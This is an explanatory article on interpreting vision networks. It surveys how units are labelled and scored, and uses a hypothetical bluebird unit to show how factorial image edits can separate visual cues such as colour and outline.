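# Testing which visual cues drive a correctly labelled unit in a vision network

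## What a correct label leaves unknown

A vision network is a program that takes in an image and produces an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs fit a large collection of example images. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, researchers have to work out what its parts do after training. A common approach is to find the images that make one part, or unit, respond strongly and name it after them, such as a "dog" unit, a "crosswalk" unit or a "bluebird" unit.

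A unit's label can be correct without identifying which visual cue drives the unit. Suppose a unit responds strongly to photographs of bluebirds and weakly to nearly everything else. The blue plumage, the outline of a small perching bird, or the twig under its feet might produce the response, since the photographs contain all three. Finding out which of them matters requires images that contain some of these cues without the others, and such images are rare among ordinary photographs.

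### Units and activations

The first layer of a vision network works on the pixels of an image, and each later layer works on the numbers the previous layer produces. In GoogLeNet, a much-studied image classifier, early layers detect edges, and later layers combine edges into textures, textures into patterns, and patterns into parts of objects, according to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of a longer article with the same title.

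A unit is any one measurable response inside the network, and its activation is the number it returns for an image. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole image. The filter's response at one position is a neuron, and the grid of its responses at all positions is a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes neurons from channels and also studies class outputs. A class output is the final score a classifier gives one category, such as goldfish, and it is also a unit.

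Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features are units that come from a second model, trained on the network's activations. Individual neurons often respond to unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. An SAE is meant to separate such mixtures by rewriting a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set. For an activation vector $z$, a common version computes $f(z) = \mathrm{TopK}(zW + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. It then reconstructs $z$ from $f(z)$. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of this type, with 8,192 features each, on the image encoders of two models that take both images and text as input.

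Most of these units return many numbers per image, one for each position in a convolutional grid or each image patch in a vision transformer. Researchers pool these into a single activation, usually by taking the average and sometimes the maximum. The choice can change how images rank. Suppose a grid has 49 positions. If one image produces an activation of 49 at one position and zero elsewhere, its average is 1 and its maximum is 49. If a second image produces an activation of 2 everywhere, both are 2, so it ranks above the first image only when researchers use the average. Averaging therefore favours cues that cover much of the picture, as backgrounds do, over small ones such as a beak.

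Each position also has a receptive field, the part of the image that can influence the unit there. This is a small patch in early layers but can be most of the image in deep layers, so the place where a unit fires need not contain everything that makes it fire. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes a unit that activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals around. A map of its activation would highlight the grass, even though the unit's response also depends on the animal nearby.

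### How a unit gets its name

The simplest way to name a unit is to run a large set of images through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at the top few. If they all show bluebirds, we label it a bluebird unit. Automated methods are more careful versions of this.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with images in which people had already marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. For each unit $k$ they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged its activation map to the size of the image and kept the region $M_k(x)$ above that level. They then measured how well this region matches the region $L_c(x)$ marked with concept $c$, using intersection over union:

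$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The top of the fraction is the number of pixels that lie in both regions, and the bottom is the number that lie in at least one, both summed over the dataset. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two regions with the same total area pass if they overlap on about 8 percent of that area. Several concepts can pass the threshold for the same unit, and the method keeps only the one with the highest score.

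*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduces MILAN, which labels each unit with a written phrase instead of a concept from a fixed list. MILAN represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. A captioning model trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units then proposes phrases, and MILAN picks one with a high value of $\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$. Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe the images $E$ with the phrase $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability of the phrase regardless of the unit. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises phrases that would fit almost any unit.

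*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without annotated images. It uses CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and text and can score how well any word fits any image. The method scores a large vocabulary against a set of images, records the unit's average activation on each image, and chooses the word whose scores best track the activations. The similarity measure that worked best gives most weight to the images on which the unit responds strongly.

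All three methods compare a unit's activations with the content of unaltered images, which makes it hard to tell apart cues that occur together. The pixel labels in *Network Dissection* do not remove this difficulty, because one pixel can carry several labels. A pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". For one unit, the method returned "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". A crosswalk is made of horizontal lines, so the overlap score does not show whether the unit would also respond to a window blind.

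### Why photographs do not separate the cues

A cue is a property of the image that can change a unit's activation. Take two candidate cues for the bluebird unit, blue colour and bird outline, and suppose for simplicity that each is either present or absent and that the activation is either high or low. The unit might then follow any of these rules:

| What the unit requires | Blue bird | Grey car | Blue jacket | Red bird |
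|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | high | low | high | low |
| Bird outline | high | low | low | high |
| Both together | high | low | low | low |
| Either one | high | low | high | high |

The first two columns are the same in every row, so if the dataset holds only bluebirds and things that are neither blue nor birds, all four rules fit it perfectly. Adding more photographs of the same kind would not help distinguish the rules. Feather texture, branches and printed captions (stock photographs and field guides often have the bird's name on them) bring the number of cues to five, which gives 32 possible combinations. Most bluebird photographs fall into the few combinations where nearly all the cues are present.

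Real datasets contain blue jackets and red birds, so the problem is slightly less severe than the table suggests, and these images are worth checking when studying a bluebird unit. But they differ from bluebird photos in too many ways at once. A blue jacket lacks the outline, the feathers and the branch, so we can conclude from a low activation that blue alone isn't enough, but not which missing cue would have helped. An American robin on a branch is closer to a fair comparison because both birds are thrushes, though the robin is bigger and stands differently. Lists of top images also tend to leave out these exceptions. A jacket that produces half the activation of a bluebird will never make the top 15, even though it may be the most informative image in the dataset.

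Even when researchers design the whole dataset, a correct label can leave it unclear which cue a unit uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the moons were smaller. Judging by shape, counting white pixels or checking the corner would therefore each give the right answer on every ordinary test image. The network's reliance on location became clear only when the stars and moons appeared in new corners and accuracy fell to chance. Its output units had correct labels from the start, because each output is labelled with its class by construction.

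Something similar happens with units inside larger networks. *Feature Visualization* describes a GoogLeNet unit of this kind. A computer-generated image optimised to activate the unit showed eyes and the downward curves of a dog's head. Further images, also optimised to differ from one another, included some with no eyes and one with upward curves, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. A photograph of a spoon also activated it, but the spoon resembled dog fur in both texture and colour, so the photograph does not settle which of the two was responsible.

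Ferrando and colleagues found a close match to the bluebird problem. From a feature's top images, a language model produced the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." They then added the same feature directly to the network's internal activity while it processed a blank white image, and had the model describe what it was given. It described thin, intertwining branches with dark berries. On one of their two models, labels from top images with the active regions shown as heatmaps named an animal for 125 of 300 such features, while the blank-image method did so for none. They had chosen the 300 features for the largest disagreement between the methods, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how common the error is among features in general. When they blacked out the inactive parts of the images instead of using heatmaps, the count fell to 19 of 300. This suggests that the visible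 surroundings caused much of the problem, though blacking them out cannot separate cues that occupy the same pixels, such as a bluebird's blue color and its feathers.

### Two different claims

Labelling a unit "bluebird" means claiming that, over natural images, its average activation is higher when a bluebird is present than when it is absent. Claiming that a cue drives the unit means that changing only that property of an image $x$, to make a version $x'$, moves the activation from $a(x)$ to $a(x')$. The label can be correct whichever of the rules in the table the unit follows. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026), which has a model name units by comparing the satellite images that activate them most and least, calls a label "a hypothesis about the visual content of a neuron", and that seems about right.

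People who have seen only a unit's top images are not very good at predicting which parts of an image drive it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021) showed participants two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a grey or coloured square over a different place, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Guessing gives 50 percent. Participants with no other information got 60 percent right, presumably by assuming that the main object matters, and those who had studied example images that activate the unit got 66 to 67 percent. The squares were placed where they reduced the activation most and least, so the contrast was as large as possible. Participants saw no written label, but a one-word summary of the example images would probably not have helped them more than the images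 did.

The question of which cues drive a unit is easily confused with the question of how the unit affects the network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls the unit's effect on behaviour its causal contribution, and separates this from selectivity, meaning what the unit responds to. Researchers study causal contribution by switching units off and watching the output. A cue claim is about how the image affects the unit, so switching the bluebird unit off would not show whether blue activates it.

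### Kinds of cue

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it. Their example of a spurious feature is fingers for the category "band aid". For bluebirds, the outline, feathers and blue colour are core, while branches and captions are spurious. The word "always" fits the colour poorly, though, because female bluebirds are much greyer than males.

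Shortcut cues are a separate matter, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that they still have no unified formal definition. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) contrasts a shortcut, which is easier to extract from the image but less reliable, with a core feature, which is more reliable but harder to extract. Geirhos and colleagues give a definition that is more useful for testing units, in which a shortcut feature works on ordinary test images but fails when conditions change. By that definition, a core cue can be a shortcut. For example, blue belongs to the bluebird, but a unit that responded to blue alone would still go wrong on the jacket.

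A cue is sufficient if it raises the activation when the rest of the object is absent, and necessary if removing it lowers the activation while everything else stays. A cue can have either property without the other. Under the "both together" rule in the table, blue and outline are each necessary, but neither is sufficient. Under the "either one" rule, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so removing blue from a bluebird would not change the activation, and a careless tester might take that as proof that the unit ignores colour. Real activations come in degrees, so in practice a test measures how much of the response a cue restores on its own, or how much is lost when it is removed.

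*LINE* (2026), a labelling method, checks its labels by using an image generator to remove the named object. For units labelled "volcano" and "steam train", activation fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that something about the volcano is necessary for activation. But the edit removed the volcano's outline, colour and texture together, so it supports the label without showing which cue drives the unit.

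Finding the cue does not by itself make the label wrong, because the cue is often part of the category. For *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), crowd workers judged 5,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and an important feature. They rated the feature as core in 4,370 pairs and spurious in 630. If blue is both necessary and sufficient to activate the bluebird unit, "bluebird" is still a fair description of what activates it in ordinary photographs, but it would be a mistake to expect the unit to fire on a bluebird in a black-and-white photograph.

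## Checking that the unit fires on its category

Before testing why a unit fires on bluebirds, we need to check that it does. If the unit responds to most small birds, or to only a few of the bluebird photographs, the result of a test of colour against outline is hard to interpret. To check, we show the network photographs of known categories, preferably not the ones used to produce the label, and measure how well the unit's activation separates bluebirds from everything else. Researchers use several such measures, and the same unit can pass on one and fail on another.

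### Measures of selectivity

Suppose we pick a threshold and count every activation above it as a "bluebird" response. Three rates describe how well this works:

- The hit rate (or recall, or sensitivity) is the share of bluebird photographs above the threshold.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of all other photographs above the threshold.
- Precision is the share of the photographs above the threshold that show bluebirds.

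Take an invented set of 10,000 photographs, 100 of them of bluebirds, and one unit at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Bluebirds above it | Others above it | Precision | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 of 100 | 1 of 9,900 | 90% | 9% | 0.01% |
| Low | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% | 90% | 10% |

Nine of the unit's top ten images show bluebirds, but those ten alone make the unit look more selective than it is. The other 91 bluebirds are further down the list, mixed with other things. Lowering the threshold captures most of them, but then eleven out of every twelve images above it show something else. Precision is this low largely because bluebirds are rare in this set. If half the photographs showed bluebirds, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 90 percent.

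Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from the highest activation to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random bluebird photograph activates the unit more than a random photograph of something else. It is 0.5 for a unit that performs at chance and 1 for perfect separation. Connecting the points from the table's two rows and the curve's end points with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.90. Unlike precision, the AUC does not depend on how rare bluebirds are.

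Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) compares averages. With $\mu_A$ for the mean activation on images of class $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ for the mean on all other images, it is

$$\mathrm{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

A unit that averages 3 on bluebirds and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

### The dispute over object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed how far these measures can diverge on real units. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, they applied the measures to AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They used the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers (hidden layers are those between the image and the class outputs).

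Gale and colleagues were responding to a claim that layers in vision networks contain object detectors. In 2015 Zhou and colleagues had shown people the 60 images that activated a unit most and asked what the images had in common. Zhou and colleagues called the unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of the images fitted one description. Gale and colleagues approximated this test by computing precision, the share of a unit's top 60 images that belonged to the best-fitting ImageNet class.

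By that standard, and by CCMAS, some units looked very selective. In the last hidden layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9. But Gale and colleagues also measured the percentage of a class's images that activated a unit more than every image from the other classes did. The highest percentage for any unit in the network was 8 percent, for a Monarch butterfly unit with a precision of 0.97.

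A second Monarch unit is much like the invented bluebird example. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarchs. But the dataset contained 1,241 Monarchs, so the hit rate at that threshold was 5 percent. 72 of the Monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all.

CCMAS was misleading in a different way. Many units return zero for most images, which makes $\mu_{\neg A}$ tiny, so a few strong responses within a class can push the score towards 1. The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had only 11 images of the relevant class among its top 100. Another unit scored 0.81 for both "maypole" and "chainsaw", but the most common class among its top images was "orangutan".

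Gale and colleagues then examined units that Network Dissection's overlap score had identified as bus detectors in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. No unit had more than 58 bus photographs among the 100 that activated it most. The unit with the highest overlap score in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet had none, although bus photographs activated it, on average, about three times as strongly as other photographs did.

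They concluded from this that the hidden layers of such networks do not learn object detectors, because even the most selective units either miss most of their category or respond to too many images outside it. They thought the butterfly unit was responding to unknown features more common in Monarchs than in other categories, which is a good description of a unit whose cue nobody has identified yet.

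They report a false-alarm rate above 99 percent for the second Monarch unit at the threshold that best separated Monarchs from the rest. By this they mean the share of images above the threshold that were not Monarchs, which is one minus the precision. Monarchs made up only about 1 in 580 of the photographs, so even a fairly selective unit would score badly on this measure. The false-alarm rate usually means the share of non-Monarch images that are above the threshold. The unit's informedness, which is the hit rate minus this usual false-alarm rate, was 0.82, so the usual false-alarm rate was at most 18 percent and the AUC was at least 0.82.

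Some evidence supports the opposing reading. Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the corresponding categories more than recognition of others, though this shows how a unit contributes to the network's performance, not what it responds to. Finding 58 buses in the top 100 photographs is also far above chance, since buses make up 0.3 percent of the full set. The scoring was also strict in some respects. ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, so a unit that responded to every dog would score badly on each breed, whereas Zhou's participants could have answered "dog". ImageNet also gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in the background of a street scene can count as a false alarm.

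Gale and colleagues call the question of how selective a detector must be "a terminological point". The label "Monarch" is wrong for every unit they examined if it means that a strong response guarantees a Monarch, or that every Monarch produces a strong response. It is correct for the second Monarch unit if it means only that Monarchs activate the unit more than other photographs do. A cue test needs only this weaker claim, but whoever runs it should know the hit rate, because a unit that returns zero for some Monarchs may be responding to a cue that those photographs lack.

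Some later research moved from single neurons to directions in a layer's activation space, such as SAE features. One reason was that single neurons can have mixed responses, which SAEs are meant to separate. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) also mention redundancy between neurons in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Other researchers kept studying neurons but now asked how well a particular label fits a particular unit.

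### Scoring a label with generated images

The measures so far need photographs sorted into categories, and for many labels no such collection exists. MILAN, for instance, can return any phrase at all. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, proposed generating the images from the label itself. Their method has three steps:

1. Put the label into a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of [label]" and have a text-to-image model produce a set of images, 50 in their experiments.
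2. Run these images and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and record the unit's average activation on each image. The control set usually comes from the dataset that the network learned from.
3. Compare the activations on the generated images, $A_1$, with those on the control photographs, $A_0$.

For the comparison they use the AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD):

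$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{A}_1 - \bar{A}_0}{s(A_0)}$$

AUC is the fraction of all pairs of one control photograph and one generated image in which the generated image produces the higher activation. $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 for such a pair and 0 otherwise. In the MAD formula, $\bar{A}_1$ and $\bar{A}_0$ are the mean activations for the generated images and the control photographs, and $s(A_0)$ is the standard deviation over the control photographs. If the control photographs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the generated images average 3, the MAD is 4. MAD complements AUC, which depends only on the order of the activations. If every generated image produced a slightly higher activation than every control photograph, the AUC would be 1, and the MAD would show how small the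 difference was.

Kopf and colleagues tested whether the scores were reliable by applying them to class outputs, whose correct labels are known. They took 50 outputs from each of four classifiers. The true class names received an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the classifier, and randomly chosen class names received 0.44 to 0.49. The researchers also compared the networks' responses to generated images and real photographs of the same class. Generated images activated the matching class outputs slightly more, but the two distributions overlapped heavily.

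The labelling methods differed greatly in hidden layers. For 50 units in the layer just before the output of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, while MILAN's had 0.44, which is no better than chance. MILAN's low score may be partly due to the image generator, which has difficulty drawing labels that MILAN often produces, such as "white areas" or "nothing". A low score can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the generated images don't show it, and the only way to tell is to look at the images. This matters particularly for cue testing, because the best description of a unit that follows a single cue may be something like "blue areas".

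### Searching for a better label

*LINE* uses this kind of scoring to search for a unit's label. It keeps a scoreboard of candidate labels for each unit, starting with the names of ten ImageNet classes, the five whose photographs activate the unit most and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model is given the scoreboard and generates a new label. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures is the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model generates a label that summarizes the three best candidates, and this label is scored the same way. *LINE* then chooses the label with the highest score.

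For one ResNet50 unit, the search began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and remained the best label. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66. The search also wasted two rounds on "dumbbell" and "barbell", which already had scores, and never tested why a pool table activated the unit. Across all the networks tested, the winning label was absent from the initial vocabulary for about a quarter of the units.

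On 100 units of the ImageNet-trained ResNet50, the labels from *LINE* had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. The gap probably overstates the benefit of the search, because CLIP-Dissect chose from 20,000 common English words without the ImageNet class names, while LINE started from those names. When Kopf and colleagues added the class names to CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary, it reached the 0.95 mentioned above on the same layer, though with a different sample of units.

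The test is also somewhat circular, because the same image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, produced the images for both finding the labels and grading them. When FLUX replaced it in the search but not in the grading, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.95 and the MAD from 5.28 to 4.92. The labels still beat the competing methods, but these small drops show that the score partly reflects a match between generators.

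*LINE* therefore includes a test without generated images. A separate image-and-text model, SigLIP, rates how well each ordinary photograph fits the label, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the unit's activations. The choice of generator made little difference on this test, but the correlations were very low for every method. The best average on the ImageNet-trained ResNet50 was about 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. So images that fit a label can activate a unit strongly even when the label predicts very little about how the unit responds to the dataset as a whole.

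According to *LINE*, neither AUC nor MAD passes all the sanity checks that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng proposed in 2025 for evaluating labels. Both formulas use only images of the label and a broad control set, so a label that is too narrow can still score very well. If a unit responds equally to all small birds, generated images of bluebirds will activate it more than almost every control photograph, and "bluebird" will get an AUC near 1. Photographs of robins and sparrows would expose the mistake, but a general control set contains few of them. Anyone checking a bluebird unit should add similar categories and report the false-alarm rate for those separately.

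### Labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Recent evidence is mixed on whether SAE features in vision models are easier to label than neurons, as they are supposed to be. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label lets a reader predict a feature's activation. The researchers divided each image into a four-by-four grid and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model took the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the activations on ten new images, five that strongly activated the feature and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations across the squares.

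They repeated this for 27 combinations of image encoder, dataset and SAE type. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. TopK SAEs scored lowest, at 0.02 to 0.16, but the ones tested kept about 20 percent of their features active, which is a lot for a method meant to keep only a few. The best-scoring type kept under 1 percent active.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the features. Captions lose visual detail, so an explanation that relies on them may be too vague even when the feature itself is clear. The captions did contain useful information, since shuffling them lowered the score in one set-up from 0.35 to about zero. In a small study, 16 participants did worse than the language model, averaging 0.51 against its 0.66 for a feature that responded to branches, and 0.63 against 0.88 for one that responded to water. These two labels scored reasonably well, so the low averages do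 not mean that every SAE label is bad.

Other common measures did not help separate good features from bad ones. Chiaburu and colleagues found that one of them, the similarity between a feature's activating images, did not track the prediction score. For a cue test, it is therefore safer to check the feature of interest on labelled photographs than to rely on an overall score for its SAE.

### Why a high score does not identify the cue

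A bluebird unit could pass all of these tests, with a high hit rate, few false alarms even on other small birds, and an AUC of 0.99 on generated images, and we still would not know which cue drives it. An image generator given the word "bluebird" will usually draw a blue bird with feathers, often on a branch, because that is what pictures of bluebirds look like. *LINE* varies the camera angle and lighting between images, but the bird's colour, outline and plumage still appear together, as they do in the photographs, so the generated images cannot show which of them the unit responds to.

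The way the AUC is calculated makes this worse. Suppose 1 percent of the control photographs show some other blue object, such as a jacket, and a unit that responds only to blue activates as strongly for these as for the generated bluebirds. Its AUC would be at least 0.99. A unit that required both blue and a bird's outline would score 1.00 if the control set contained no bluebirds. A difference of at most 0.01 is too small to tell the two units apart when the AUCs of real labels vary by several times that much.

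The bluebirds that the unit misses are more informative than the score because they can suggest which cue to test first. If most are the greyer females, for example, colour is the obvious choice.

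## Designing the test and reading its results

The standard way to test the suspected cues separately is a factorial design, a set of images covering every combination of the cues. Two cues that can each be present or absent give four kinds of image.

### Choosing the cues and making the images

Candidate cues come from two sets of images. The images that activate the unit most show what usually accompanies a strong response. The second set contains near misses, which are bluebirds that activate the unit weakly and other things that activate it at, say, half the level of a bluebird. These show where the pattern fails. Suppose all the top images show a blue bird on a branch. If the near misses include a blue jacket but no empty branches, even though the dataset has many, colour is a better candidate than the branch.

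Each additional cue doubles the number of combinations, so with many candidates it makes sense to screen them using a few images per combination and then test the strongest two more carefully. *Two-Level (2k) Factorial Designs*, a set of statistics course notes, lists this kind of screening as a common use of the design.

All four kinds of image can come from one photograph. Starting with a bluebird, a researcher can recolour the bird grey, replace it with a toy car of the same blue and size, or do both, while keeping the background, lighting and position the same. A network can process all four versions, so the researcher can measure the effect of colour for each photograph. Most experiments don't allow this, because a patient in a drug trial, for example, takes either the drug or the placebo, and nobody sees what the other would have done. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs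 using the potential outcomes model* (2012) notes that researchers can take the median or quantiles of such individual effects as well as the average. These would reveal whether a few photographs behave differently from the rest.

The test should start from new photographs, not the top images used to find the cue. If a coincidence among the top images suggested the cue, testing it on those same images will tend to confirm it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that analyses with this flaw gave neuroscientists spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. The top images were also chosen for their extreme activations, so almost any change to them will lower the activation, even a change to something irrelevant.

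The next step is a manipulation check, which tests whether the images vary the cues as intended. For colour, we can measure the hue of the pixels inside the object's outline. For shape, we can reduce the images to black silhouettes and ask people which ones show birds. A separate classifier could also judge the silhouettes, but we should not use the network under test, because it might make the same mistakes as the unit. We should discard failed images before recording any activations, because seeing the results could bias which ones we discard.

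A raw activation of 3.2 can't be interpreted without comparing it to the unit's natural range. One way to do this is to divide by the unit's average activation on unedited bluebird photographs, so that 1.00 means "as strong as for a bluebird". We should also report the percentile among ordinary photographs. A response of 0.15 is above the 97th percentile for a unit that returns zero for 97 percent of photographs, but it could be near the bottom for a unit that is moderately active on everything.

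### The bluebird unit worked through

Suppose the test of the hypothetical bluebird unit gives these average responses, as fractions of its response to bluebird photographs:

| | Bird | Not a bird |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Not blue | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Write $Y_{11}$ for the blue bird, $Y_{10}$ for the blue non-bird, $Y_{01}$ for the non-blue bird and $Y_{00}$ for the image with neither cue. The colour effect is the average change in the response when blue is added, first to birds and then to non-birds:

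$$\text{colour} = \frac{(Y_{11} - Y_{01}) + (Y_{10} - Y_{00})}{2} = \frac{0.85 + 0.75}{2} = 0.80$$

The shape effect is the same calculation for the change from non-bird to bird:

$$\text{shape} = \frac{(Y_{11} - Y_{10}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00})}{2} = \frac{0.20 + 0.10}{2} = 0.15$$

The interaction measures how much more the colour matters for birds than for non-birds:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = 0.85 - 0.75 = 0.10$$

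These results support changing the label from "bluebird" to something like "blue objects, slightly more for blue birds". Blue is nearly sufficient, since a blue car produces 80 percent of the response to a bluebird, and largely necessary, since a bird of another colour produces only 15 percent.

The revised label holds only for the kinds of images tested. If every non-bird was a small object in the middle of the picture, we do not know how the unit responds to a blue sky. The shape effect also covers everything that distinguishes the birds from the cars, including outline, feathers and beak. Separating these would require a third factor, such as whether the cars are covered in feathers.

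Published effects are not always comparable because papers use different conventions. *Two-Level (2k) Factorial Designs* divides the interaction by two, which would give 0.05 for the bluebird unit. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, use the undivided version and show how the two main effects depend on weighting. The colour effect of 0.80 gives birds and non-birds equal weight. A regression that codes each cue as 0 or 1 and includes the interaction gives a colour coefficient of 0.75, because that coefficient measures the effect of colour only in images without a bird. Weighting by how often birds appear in ordinary photographs would also give a figure close to 0.75. Weighting changes the main effects only when there is an interaction, and the interaction here is small, so the choice of weighting matters little.

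A small interaction is hard to interpret because its sign can change with the scale of measurement. The bluebird unit's interaction is 0.10 when we subtract responses, but it is negative when we compare ratios, because blue multiplies the response to a non-bird by 16 and the response to a bird by less than 7. The 0.10 is therefore weak evidence that the unit combines the two cues in any special way.

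Main effects can also mislead. *Two-Level (2k) Factorial Designs* describes an experiment on how long a machine tool lasts. Raising the cutting speed added about 9 hours to the tool's life at one cutting angle and removed 8.5 at the other, so the average change was only 0.3 hours. A vision unit would show the same pattern if blue raised its response to birds and lowered its response to everything else. The four averages should therefore always accompany the effects.

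### Cues that are both needed, and cues that can replace each other

Consider again a unit that needs both blue and a bird, and one that accepts either:

| Unit | Blue bird | Blue non-bird | Non-blue bird | Neither | Colour effect | Shape effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Accepts either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The two units have identical colour and shape effects, and only the interaction tells them apart.

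Many tests skip the factorial design and delete one cue at a time from an ordinary photograph. This works for the unit that needs both cues, because recolouring the bluebird or replacing it with a blue car reduces the response to 0. For the unit that accepts either cue, each edit leaves the response at 1, so a tester would miss both cues unless they removed them together.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would identify neither as a cause. Mueller writes about the parts inside a network, which researchers often switch off one by one, but the same reasoning applies to cues in an image.

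Adding one cue at a time to an image with neither has the opposite weakness. Each addition raises the response of the unit that accepts either cue from 0 to 1, but has no effect on the unit that needs both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works out the same two results for network components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that a search that restores components one at a time, and drops each one that seems to make no difference, will find only one of two components that are both needed. Mueller's remedy is to both remove causes that are present and add causes that are absent. With two cues, this means measuring the response to all four combinations.

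Which direction works better also depends on where we start. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) analyses an OR gate, which is on when at least one of its two inputs is on. When the inputs are usually off, switching on either one will probably change the output. When they are usually on, changing the output generally requires switching off both. Photographs of bluebirds are like the second case because they contain nearly all of the candidate cues. They are therefore a poor starting point for single deletions, although they are the obvious images to edit.

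Mueller notes that causes in networks often add up instead of fully replacing one another, in which case deleting any one of them has a measurable effect, though it can be small. For example, a unit's four responses might be 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0, in the order of the table. Deleting colour then lowers the response by only 0.10 and deleting shape by only 0.05, but adding blue to an image with neither cue raises it by 0.95.

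A unit that simply adds its cues and then limits the total can respond only to both cues together, or equally to either one. Suppose a unit adds 1 for blue and 1 for a bird's outline, subtracts 1, and sets any negative total to zero. It responds only when both cues are present. If it subtracts nothing but cannot exceed 1, it responds equally to either cue or both. Where the network allows it, recording the total before the limit applies would show whether the cues interact or are only added.

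### Other explanations for a result, and how to rule them out

Edited images often look odd, which can lower or raise a unit's activation for reasons unrelated to the cue. For comparison, we make a sham edit, using the same software to change the blue to a slightly different blue or replace the bluebird with another bluebird. If the sham edit lowers the response from 1.00 to 0.70, a drop to 0.65 after recolouring the bird grey is very little evidence about the effect of colour. We can also measure how other units in the same layer respond to the edited images. If recolouring the bird reduces the responses of units for cats and bridges just as much, the effect is not specific to the bluebird unit.

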